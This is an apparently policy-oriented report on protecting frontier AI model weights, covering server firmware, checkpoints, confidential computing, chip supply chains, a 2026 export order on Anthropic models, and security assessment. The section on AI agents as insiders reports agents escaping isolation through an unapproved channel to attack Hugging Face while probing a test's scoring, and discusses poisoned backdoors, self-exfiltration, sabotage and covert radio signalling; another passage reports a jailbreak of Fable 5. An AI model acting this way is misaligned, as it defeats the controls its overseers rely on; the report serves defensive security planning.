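A typical server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on its main circuit board. Administrators use it to restart and repair the server remotely, even when the server is off. The controller can also replace firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk, and Guo and Tomlinson count it among the most significant threats to AI data centers.

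NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the controllers' firmware and developed nine working attacks. It warns that an attacker who takes over one controller could gain lasting access to a whole fleet.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive tier, because whoever controls it controls the systems below it. A lab can give this network its own cables, use a different password or key for each controller, and vet the companies that supply the firmware.

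It should also limit how many servers one command can change. If a cluster has 10,000 servers and the update tool can change only 100 an hour, a malicious update would take more than four days to reach them all. Overriding the limit should require two people. The cap on outgoing traffic should apply to all the controllers combined, because 1,000 of them leaking 1 megabit per second each could send out 1 TB in just over two hours.

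### Frequent checkpoints

Hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so training runs save checkpoints often. A 90-day run that saves every three hours writes 720 checkpoints. At 12 TB each, the checkpoints for a trillion-parameter model would fill about 8,600 TB. Storage systems may create more copies by moving older files to cheaper disks.

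If the lab keeps only the latest three checkpoints and one from each week, it ends the run with about 16. It can also save checkpoints less often by using software that recovers from small failures without them. Guo and Tomlinson describe a method that recalculates only the lost part of a training step.

The cluster should encrypt each checkpoint before sending it to storage and sign it with a key that the storage administrators can't use. When training resumes, the software should reject any checkpoint without a valid signature. This need not slow training much, because a 12 TB checkpoint split across 1,000 servers is 12 GB per server, which a modern processor can encrypt in seconds.

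A signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the cluster saved it, but not that the training ran correctly. Defective chips sometimes return wrong results without reporting an error, and sabotage could look much the same. Repeating a sample of the calculations on other chips would help catch both.

Staff who suspect tampering must decide whether to stop the training run. At the earlier estimate of $500 million a month for an idle $30 billion campus, each idle hour costs about $700,000, so a security officer who needs an executive's permission may wait too long to ask. The Foundation recommends written response plans for weight theft, poisoned checkpoints and manipulated training data. These should specify who can stop a run without permission and which checkpoint to return to. An intruder may have been inside for weeks, so the lab should keep some older checkpoints.

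### Confidential computing for copies in many places

A model served from 20 data centers, with 50 groups of chips in each, has 1,000 copies in memory. The lab may not own the buildings or be their only tenant. Guo and Tomlinson warn that on shared machines, a chip that isn't properly cleared after one customer's job may expose leftover data to the next.

The lab doesn't need 1,000 stored files, because each site can keep one encrypted copy and decrypt it only inside approved chips. Confidential computing makes this possible by protecting data from the computer that hosts the chip. The version that Thiergart and colleagues require in the SL5 overlay works as follows:

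1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip, which serves as its identity.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, rejects anything unsigned and records what it loaded.
3. The chip signs that record and sends it to the lab's key server. This proof is called attestation. The host computer can pass it on but can't forge it.
4. If the record matches an approved configuration, the key server sends the key to the chip in encrypted form.
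5. The chip blocks the host from its memory and only then decrypts the weights.
6. Chips that share a model verify one another's identity and encrypt the data they exchange.
7. The chip encrypts its results before it lets the host read them.

An administrator who controls the host then sees only encrypted data. This would prevent someone from reading the weights from the memory of a machine running the model, which a split key does not prevent. But the chip still has to compute on unencrypted weights, so they are exposed to anyone who can get inside the chip itself.

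### What current chips provide

NVIDIA offers confidential computing with attestation on its last three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. The links between chips have been a weak point. In one multi-chip mode, NVIDIA removed the encryption on these links to improve performance. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. NVIDIA lists the rack as in full production.

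The next table compares these products with the overlay, which assessed Blackwell in March 2026.

| Protection | What the SL5 overlay requires | What products provide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and attestation | The chip proves its identity and firmware without trusting the host | Available on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, though the proof is only as good as the maker's design |
| Closed memory | The chip itself controls who can read its memory | Blackwell relies on a protected area in the host's processor |
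| Encrypted links | Hardware encrypts all data between chips | Vera Rubin NVL72 does this within a rack |
| Safe sequences of operations | A compromised host cannot combine approved operations to extract weights | Thiergart and colleagues found no such protection in current products |
| Physical attack | The chip resists or detects tampering wherever data is readable | Commercial products exclude physical attacks from the threats they address |

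Rubin probably closes the security gap in links within a rack. But its protected area still includes ordinary processors, so it may not meet the requirement that the AI chip's defenses work without relying on them.

Operations that are harmless alone can leak a model's weights when run in sequence. Suppose one approved operation reads a weight and another copies a number into the model's output. A compromised host could alternate them until it had copied the whole model off the chip. To prevent this, firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or the lab could merge them into larger programs and verify that none of these programs leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether either method is practical for training and for research on a model's internals.

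Commercial designs do not cover physical attacks, so the building's security has to protect against them. Attestation can prove that a chip is genuine, but the chip may still be in an attacker's possession. A lab that rents space in someone else's data center should therefore not treat attestation as a substitute for locked racks, guards and a two-person rule.

Customers also have limited means of checking the manufacturer's claims. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an academic study of NVIDIA's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers found security problems and reported them to NVIDIA.

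Protection appears to slow inference only slightly. NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal performance in its tests, but that figure doesn't cover training. The company also advertises that customers can protect a model without changing their code, but some functions of its programming software don't work in the protected mode, according to an NVIDIA operations guide. A lab should test its own training code before it orders thousands of chips based on these claims.

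### Buying chips from a few firms

Someone who alters a chip's design or manufacture can add a back door that bypasses all these protections. The overlay uses the supply chain family of controls in SP 800-53 to require labs to keep an inventory of suppliers, inspect critical hardware and pass security terms down to subcontractors.

Before accepting a delivery, the lab must test a sample of chips to confirm that the host can't read their memory, that attestation works and that they reject unsigned firmware. If each chip has the same independent chance of being altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is:

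1 − (1 − share of chips altered)^(number tested)

If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If an attacker alters only 10 chips in 100,000, the chance falls to 3%. The test also has to detect the alteration, which may be invisible until the attacker activates it. Sampling is therefore good at finding a faulty or counterfeit batch but poor at finding a few sabotaged chips. The lab can make targeting harder by randomly choosing which chips go into its enclaves, so nobody at the supplier knows where a particular chip will end up.

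A defense program has stronger options. It can require clearances and foreign-ownership checks through classified contracts. It can also have sensitive chips made through the government's Trusted Foundry program, which private companies can use only when working for the government.

Chips are scarce, so if a lab rejects a shipment or insists on a new security feature, the supplier can sell to someone else, even though the lab may spend more on chips than most defense programs do. Switching to another chip also means rewriting software. SecurityWeek reports that shortages often lead new AI data centers to use less suitable processors with weaker isolation.

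The overlay calls for several suppliers where feasible and other safeguards where not. Labs would have more influence if they and the big cloud companies asked for the same features while the next chip was still being designed. A company can also design its own chips, as Google does, which gives it control over the security features but still leaves it dependent on outside factories. The think tank IAPS warns that AI data centers also depend on some components made in China and recommends that governments identify them and move production to more trusted places.

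### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, for example by writing and running code. Agents may hold passwords, change the systems they work on and run in the thousands. Guo and Tomlinson count them among the insiders a data center has to guard against.

The clearance system is of little use for AI agents, which have no debts, relatives or foreign travel to investigate and can't be deterred by prison. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but hundreds joined the attack after exchanging messages through an unapproved channel. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, which is not a motive that background investigations look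 for.

An outsider could also corrupt an agent by tampering with its training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Such a behavior may appear only when the input contains a particular phrase, so a corrupted model can pass its safety tests, just as a recruited spy can pass a background check.

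Most technical controls carry over to agents, while those that rely on a person's history or fear of punishment do not.

| Existing control | Does it carry over? | How to apply it to agents |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, minimum access | Yes | Issue credentials for one task and let them expire when it ends |
| SC-7(5), block unapproved traffic | Yes | Block unapproved messages between agents as well as connections to the internet |
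| AU-10, tie actions to a person | Partly | Give each agent its own identity and record who started it |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Only with people | Never count two agents as the two approvers |
| PS-3, screening | No | Test the model, and repeat the tests after further training |
| PS-6, signed access agreements | No | Rely on technical limits |

Two-person rules work best when the approvers are independent, but copies of one model share its flaws. If a model has a 1% chance of a hidden defect that makes it approve a theft, requiring two copies to agree leaves the risk at about 1%, compared with 0.01% for two independent people who each pose a 1% risk. Using a second company's model would help, but the two models may share poisoned training data.

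People can't approve everything that agents do. If 1,000 agents each propose ten code changes a day and a careful reviewer can check 50, the lab needs 200 reviewers to check them all. Because the overlay doesn't require full human review for experiments in confined environments, people can concentrate on code that will enter a weight enclave. An agent skilled at finding software flaws may escape from an environment confined by software alone, so separate machines are safer for the most capable agents.

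Thiergart and colleagues include models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab among the threats SL5 must address, but their draft has no measures specific to such models. They do raise the possibility that an advanced model could send messages by varying the radio signals its chips give off, which is another reason to shield the racks.

One person should be able to suspend all the agents' credentials immediately. The lab also needs enough staff who can run the cluster without agents, or it will hesitate to suspend the credentials.

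## Applying national-security rules in a commercial lab

In June 2026 the government applied a nationality rule to two of Anthropic's models, and the company shut them off for every customer within hours. A defense program usually knows the citizenship of everyone involved, but a commercial lab has customers it has never met, foreign researchers on its staff, and rivals that may not follow the same rules.

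### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for cyber defense. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

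At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from both models. The ban applied inside and outside the country and included the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time.

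*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

On 26 June Commerce let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). It withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, and that its letter sets no criteria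 for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

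Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, even though the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

For people inside the United States, the order depended on the idea that letting a foreigner use the model "releases" its technology. According to Harvard Law Review, this is doubtful because a user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could argue that a rival can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but its own rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. A company sued on 23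 June and Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the question probably remains open.

The legal case for applying export controls is much stronger for weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. An employee who can read the weights directly has probably received a "release" of technology under those controls.

### What the order did for the weights

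The order restricted who could use the models, so it affected the risk of theft only by keeping some employees away from them. A lab that kept its weights on a poorly secured server could have fully complied, because the order didn't require Anthropic to encrypt files, delete copies or limit outgoing traffic.

If Commerce controlled only the weights, the burden would fall almost entirely on staff. Ordinary users would be unaffected because the weights never leave the company's servers. Export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so the control would apply to employees who are neither. That is less strict than the citizenship rule for security clearances, but Rozenshtein warns that it could still exclude some of the researchers a lab needs to fix the problem that worried the government.

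A lab can prepare for such an order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to trace indirect access through internal tools and automated agents, as well as direct logins. Labs should trace access to weights the same way, because an engineer who never opens the file may administer a program that can. The lab should keep a current list of the people and tools that can read the weights, and train a deputy for each essential job. It could then remove access for part of its staff within 90 minutes and keep running.

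### Dependence on foreign researchers

An estimated 70% of leading researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023, but an export rule would exclude fewer than that because it would not apply to citizens or permanent residents. There is little evidence yet that the June order drove people away. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Rozenshtein expects a lasting control to make recruiting abroad very difficult. Both predictions are plausible, but the order lasted only 18 days.

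The best way to limit the effect of a ban on foreign staff is to apply it to fewer jobs. Suppose a lab has 1,500 technical staff, 30% of whom are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Banning them from using the model would affect 450 people. If only 40 employees can read the weights directly, and the same share of them are foreign, a ban on that access would affect about 12. The lab could apply for licenses for those 12 or move them to other work. Discrimination law would generally stop the lab from imposing such a ban voluntarily.

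### Need-to-know and open research

People in classified programs get only the information their task requires. Lab research often works better when people can see more. For example, someone investigating a failed training run may need one team's data, another's code and a third's record of chip errors.

Limits on travel and communication at the top two of RAND's five security levels for algorithmic insights would probably change how the whole organization works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these changes to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does.

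A lab can avoid much of the conflict by protecting its weights more strictly than its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims for the fourth level for its weights but only the second for its insights. Its researchers could discuss their methods fairly freely while very few systems could read the weights. The reverse would not work, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

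Some researchers need more than the model's answers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests giving them access to the weights through vetted interfaces that limit how much data can leave. The limit would need to be set carefully because a model's internal values take up a lot of space. If one layer produces 16,000 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, recording that layer for 100,000 tokens takes 3.2 GB. A hundred researchers each doing this once a day would export 320 GB a day, about a third of the size of a 1 TB model. Researchers should therefore run the analysis inside the weight enclave and take out only the results, such as a chart or a short table.

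### Millions of users and a closed facility

When Anthropic objected to the June order, it described Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A facility with few visitors and a narrow network connection can't serve that many people.

A lab could serve a smaller group of users. About 200 firms had access to Mythos by June through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for trusted cyber defenders. At the administration's request, OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners, Wingrove and Metz report.

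The next table compares the two kinds of service, using invented numbers of users. It assumes that one facility serves everyone, that each answer arrives at 50 tokens a second, and that compression reduces the text to 1.7 bits per token.

| | Trusted partners | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in progress at once | 10,000 | 2 million |
| Outgoing speed needed | 0.85 Mbit/s | 170 Mbit/s |
| Time to steal 1 TB using the whole connection | 109 days | 13 hours |

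Limiting a model's release doesn't protect its weights if a public model uses nearly the same ones. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and some of Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would not have the classifiers and might end up with something close to Mythos 5, even if access to Mythos 5 itself was restricted.

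A lab could keep its best model in the closed facility and sell a weaker one to the public. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic already sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A lab could similarly answer most questions with a weaker model on ordinary servers and send only the hardest 5% to the facility. In the example, that would cut the outgoing speed to 8.5 Mbit/s and increase the time needed to steal the weights to 11 days. But the product would be worse whenever the software misjudged how hard a question was, and customers might leave for a rival that gave everyone its best model.

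### Who pays and who carries the loss

A profit-seeking company will usually buy a security measure only if the measure saves the company more than it costs:

benefit to the company = reduction in the chance of theft × the company's own loss

Suppose a measure costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 4%. If a theft would cost the lab $10 billion, the measure saves it an average of $600 million, which is less than the measure costs. If the total harm to everyone would be $100 billion, the measure is worth $6 billion to the country. The lab would gain from buying it only if someone else contributed more than $1.4 billion.

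A lab's own stake can be larger than this. A 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Kahn. A theft that destroyed 2% of that value would cost its owners about $19 billion. The same measure would save them about $1.2 billion, which is still less than the measure costs. Some attacks may barely affect the company. In an example from IFP, a foreign state plants a hidden flaw to exploit in wartime, and the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

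| | Defense program | Private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings and guards | The government, usually through the contract price | The lab and its investors |
| Background investigations | The government | The lab, without access to intelligence files |
| Delays caused by security | The program runs late, but the government rarely has another supplier ready | Customers can switch to a rival |
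| Theft of the secret | Mostly the armed forces and the public; the contractor may lose future work | The lab loses part of its lead; the public bears the harm from misuse |
| Choice of security level | The government sets it for every bidder | The lab's executives |

When security fails at a defense contractor or a commercial lab, the public bears most of the loss. In a defense program, the government sets the security standard on the public's behalf and pays for meeting it. A commercial lab held to the same standard without government funding would have a contractor's duties but would have to pay for them itself.

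IFP proposes that the government pay for part of the protection. The first step would be pilot facilities that run models but not train them. These could also protect a model whose importance became clear after training. Full SL5 data centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and run them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories. This would spread the cost among taxpayers, who also bear much of the risk. But a lab that moved its best model into a government facility would depend on officials for access to it.

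Requiring every American lab to meet the same standard would be cheaper for taxpayers and would stop domestic rivals from gaining an advantage by spending less on security. The requirement wouldn't bind foreign labs, so Congress would still have to decide how much delay to accept.

### What the government offered labs in 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, lists protecting American technology from theft as a goal but does not specify how labs should guard model weights. Under the order, the NSA uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

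The order calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections during that access, but it doesn't specify whether access means sending questions to the lab's servers or receiving a copy of the weights. This is the most important detail for the lab, because a copy held in a government building could also be stolen.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests unreleased models. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments and that labs supply versions with weaker safeguards. Those versions would be especially useful to a thief. If a lab has to send the weights, it should track and destroy each test copy as strictly as it does its own.

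The June security memorandum, NSPM-11, is more directly useful because it directs the Defense Secretary and the NSA's director to work with companies to stop others from stealing or copying their models, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Agencies may offer companies help with vetting and threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and research that companies "cannot undertake alone". The memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities and a set of baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies. All of this depends on funding from Congress.

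A White House policy could make weights harder for a lab to control. Under the policy, no company should be able to disable an AI system that the military relies on, or change it significantly without approval. A lab normally protects a copy of its weights by keeping the power to withhold the key. The government would probably want to hold the keys to its own copies, and the lab then couldn't cut off access if it suspected a theft. The contract should therefore specify who monitors those copies and how quickly the government must report a breach.

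The NSA is the natural source of technical advice. It has renamed its AI Security Center, and NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines security to include protecting models from theft. But the agency's public guidance in 2026 has mostly been for readers other than labs protecting their weights. A March document covers risks in the AI supply chain, such as poisoned data, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. In April, NSA (2026) joined Australia's cyber agency and others in advising organizations that adopt AI agents. A House bill listed by Congress Docket would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" against the theft of advanced AI, including privately owned systems.

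| Measure | Does it bind labs? | Effect on the protection of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce order of 12 June | It bound Anthropic until 30 June | No rule on storage; barred foreign staff |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Protections for government access, but none for the lab's own copies |
| CAISI testing agreements | Only labs that sign | May find dangerous abilities, but may also create extra copies |
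| NSPM-11 | No | Offers vetting, intelligence and technical help |
| NSA guidance | No | Useful for suppliers and agents, but not a plan for guarding weights |

The voluntary measures are not fully voluntary in practice. Spencer Fane argues that a company will find it hard to refuse a request after seeing Commerce take two models offline. The government can therefore influence labs without telling them what security would be enough.

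### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The White House discussed its framework for reviewing models with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish it, according to Semafor. Critics object that the public would not accept secret safety tests for cars or medicines. Semafor replies that AI testing is not yet advanced enough for anyone to certify a model as safe. It argues that the review mainly gives the government early knowledge of models' cyber abilities, which the government has good reason to keep private.

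There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, but it doesn't justify leaving the tests unchecked. Under the executive order, the NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outsider can catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the labs they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

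The same centers could assess how well labs protect their weights. The centers would be more independent than assessors that labs hire, though they might hesitate to criticize the agencies that fund them. Their reviews would also take time, which matters if the government has only 30 days with a model.

Secrecy is hard to reconcile with whistleblowing. An engineer who discovers that a lab's cap on outgoing traffic is switched off can't say so publicly without alerting attackers to the weakness. An employee of a defense contractor can take such a concern to the Pentagon's inspector general. Employees of a lab without government contracts have no equivalent channel, although a 2025 California law, SB 53, protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

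A lab should let at least two named people outside the management chain, such as an independent director and an outside assessor, see every security detail. Its nondisclosure agreements should state that staff can take concerns to them or to regulators without permission. Once the lab has fixed a flaw, it can usually publish what went wrong. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack showed that outsiders can describe a serious security failure without exposing any weights.

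## Checking whether the protection works

An assessor has to check whether each of a lab's security controls exists, whether it operates, and whether it would stop the attacker the lab is worried about. For example, a lab's security plan may describe a device that limits traffic leaving the enclave that holds the model weights to 1 megabit per second. The device may never have been installed, or an engineer may have switched it off to finish an urgent job. Even if it is working, a thief may get around it through the management network.

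### What each kind of check can establish

| Method | Does the control exist? | Does it operate? | Does it stop the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Only on paper | No evidence | No evidence |
| Inspection | Yes | Yes, on the day of the visit and for as long as the logs go back | Only by inference |
| Attack testing | Only if the attack runs into it | Only if the attack runs into it | Yes, for attackers no better than the testers |

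Attack testing can't replace inspection. If five controls protect the weights and testers fail to get the weights out, they may not know whether all five controls were working or whether four were switched off and they were stopped by the fifth and some luck. An inspector can find the controls that were switched off.

### How the government checks

Under NIST's assessment guide for SP 800-53, assessors can examine documents and equipment, interview staff and test individual mechanisms. The tests mostly check whether a mechanism meets its specification, for example whether the system rejects a login without a hardware key. The High baseline also requires penetration tests by an independent team (CA-8 and CA-8(1)). It doesn't require exercises that simulate a determined adversary (CA-8(2)) or attempts to get into the building (CA-8(3)), so a lab that wants them has to add them.

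DCSA reviews cleared contractors through documents, interviews and inspection. These reviews can show that a company follows the rules for classified information, but they do not include a serious attempt to steal it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, does stage mock attacks. It runs them every three years at each power plant and at the two private facilities that process highly enriched uranium. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how they work. Inspectors walk the site, study its defenses and rehearse attacks on a model of it. They then design assaults on the weak points they found, with help from active-duty special operations troops. A mock enemy force carries out these assaults with simulated weapons against a team of the site's guards, while a separate shift protects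 the site. At a power plant, the attackers try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. At the uranium facilities, they may also try to steal material.

The NRC ran 33 exercises at 18 sites in 2025. It rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal. A marginal rating means the guards saved the plant but the attackers reached some of the equipment. The NRC has rated between zero and two exercises ineffective each year since 2018.

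These results probably make the plants look somewhat safer than they are. A plant has to staff a second guard force for the exercise, so its guards know that an attack is coming. The attackers also have only the numbers, equipment and tactics that the NRC expects plants to withstand. The NRC rated every ineffective exercise since 2018 as a finding of "very low" security significance. An AI lab that used the same scale could record a test as a minor problem even if the mock attackers stole its weights.

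Guards are also only part of what a lab has to check. Cybersecurity was one of 11 security areas that the NRC inspected at power plants in 2025, but it produced 41 of the 61 findings. The NRC expects that number to fall as the plants' programs mature.

The NRC gives Congress a confidential account of each weakness and publishes only the totals. Labs could report their own tests in the same way. They should be more cautious about copying the NRC's plan to stop running the mock assaults after the 2026–2028 round and instead observe a single exercise that each operator conducts. That change would bring back some of the conflict of interest that exists when a lab accredits its own building.

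### Three leaks from classified systems

Official reviews of three large leaks show how controls failed. All three leakers had legitimate access, as the atomic spies at Los Alamos did.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists classified documents in 2013. He had taken an estimated 1.5 million, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016). Snowden rejects the committee's account, as Common Dreams' *House Intel Report Accidentally Exonerating Says Snowden* (2016) reported. He had been a system administrator, and soon after the leak the NSA's director said the agency would introduce a two-person rule for administrators, so that control had evidently been absent or incomplete. More than three years after the first disclosures, the committee was still concerned that the intelligence agencies had not done enough to prevent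 another leak on that scale.

The 2016 theft of the CIA's hacking tools is the closest of the three to a theft of weights. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that an employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes from a network where programmers built the tools. The range is wide because the network had no user activity monitoring and no robust server logs. Users also shared administrator passwords, and the network had no effective controls on copying files to removable drives. Yet officials had certified and accredited the network, and it met all of the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA monitored users on its main office network but did not require monitoring on systems that its operational teams ran themselves.

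An assessor working from those requirements would have passed the network. The CIA learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. The task force wrote that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known about it. A lab's training cluster could easily be in the same position, because research teams often build and run it separately from the company's ordinary computers.

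The task force also found some evidence that large amounts of data are harder to steal. It judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools. That folder was better protected than the rest, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to export.

Senator Ron Wyden obtained the redacted excerpt of the CIA report after lawyers introduced it as evidence in a court case, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from his office. In a letter to the Director of National Intelligence, Wyden argued that the cybersecurity lapses extended beyond one part of the intelligence community.

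Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secrets in an online chat group from about February 2022 until shortly before his arrest in April 2023, and later pleaded guilty. He needed access to a Top Secret network to maintain it, but he did not need to read the intelligence on it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that many people in his unit treated a clearance and an account as permission to read anything. On night shifts he could be alone for hours, and nobody monitored what staff printed.

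On four occasions between mid-2022 and January 2023, his colleagues saw him reading intelligence he didn't need or heard him cite it. Supervisors twice ordered him to stop. Three people knew they had a duty to report the full details to security officials but intentionally did not, and some in the unit feared that those officials might "overreact". Inspectors later rated one of the unit's oversight programs "in compliance", although many members had not completed the training it required. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, up to the rank of colonel.

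| Leak | Control | What was wrong | Check that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Two-person rule for administrators | Absent or incomplete | Asking one administrator to copy files alone |
| CIA tools | User activity monitoring | Absent, and not required on that network | Attempting an export to see who noticed |
| CIA tools | Limits on removable drives | Insufficient | Attempting to copy a large file to a drive |
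| Teixeira | Need to know | Unused | Comparing what people read with what their jobs require |
| Teixeira | Duty to report warning signs | Unused | Staging suspicious behavior |
| Teixeira | Monitoring of print jobs | Absent | Printing harmless test documents at night |

### Why the leaks give no failure rate

Defenders of the classified system can fairly reply that these cases are a biased sample. When a control stops a theft, or persuades someone not to try, the public rarely hears about it. The system protects a vast number of documents, and three leaks in a decade can't show what share of attempts succeed:

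failure rate = successful thefts ÷ attempted thefts

We don't know how many people have tried to take classified information or how many have succeeded. Snowden, Teixeira and WikiLeaks all revealed what they had, but a competent spy would not. The failure rate could therefore be lower or higher than these cases suggest. The leaks are much better evidence of how protection fails than of how often it fails, and someone designing a test needs to know how it fails.

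A failure rate that is acceptable for the government might be too high for a lab. If a government program protects 10,000 separate secrets and loses 1% of them in a year, it still has 9,900. A lab whose value is mostly in one model could lose nearly everything in a single theft.

### RAND's study of compliance regimes

Other industries have more experience making private companies follow security rules. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined the regimes for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, government clouds and defense contractors. They also reviewed earlier research and, between January and March 2025, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

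They concluded that a regime needs four things, and that companies comply less when any of them is weak:

- Leadership and capacity: an organization with the legal authority, staff and expertise to run the regime.
- Security requirements: clear standards for what companies must protect and how well.
- Verification: audits, reports or scans that establish whether companies comply.
- Enforcement: fines, loss of a license or contract, or bad publicity.

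Federal oversight of health privacy has lacked capacity. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. The chemical regime's requirements became outdated because officials did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade.

Labs can learn the most from the evidence on verification. When health officials began auditing organizations that had previously assessed themselves, they found many lacked basic safeguards. A 2019 audit of defense contractors that had vouched for their own compliance found missing multifactor authentication and poor handling of software flaws. Outside checks can also fail. Some of the scanning tools that payment card companies rely on missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates.

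Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regimes produce the best security, because companies publish little about how well their protection works. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI labs. Their study is good evidence of what makes companies comply, but these limits make it weak evidence that compliance stops a capable attacker. The CIA's network also complied with its security requirements and was still breached.

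They offer four options for AI developers.

| Option | Who takes part | Who checks | Security they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards set by law | All developers of high-risk models | Government auditors and attack testers | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers who want agencies to use their models | Outside assessors | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies that volunteer | Outside assessors | Medium to low |
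| Voluntary cooperation with government | Companies that volunteer | No common checker | Low |

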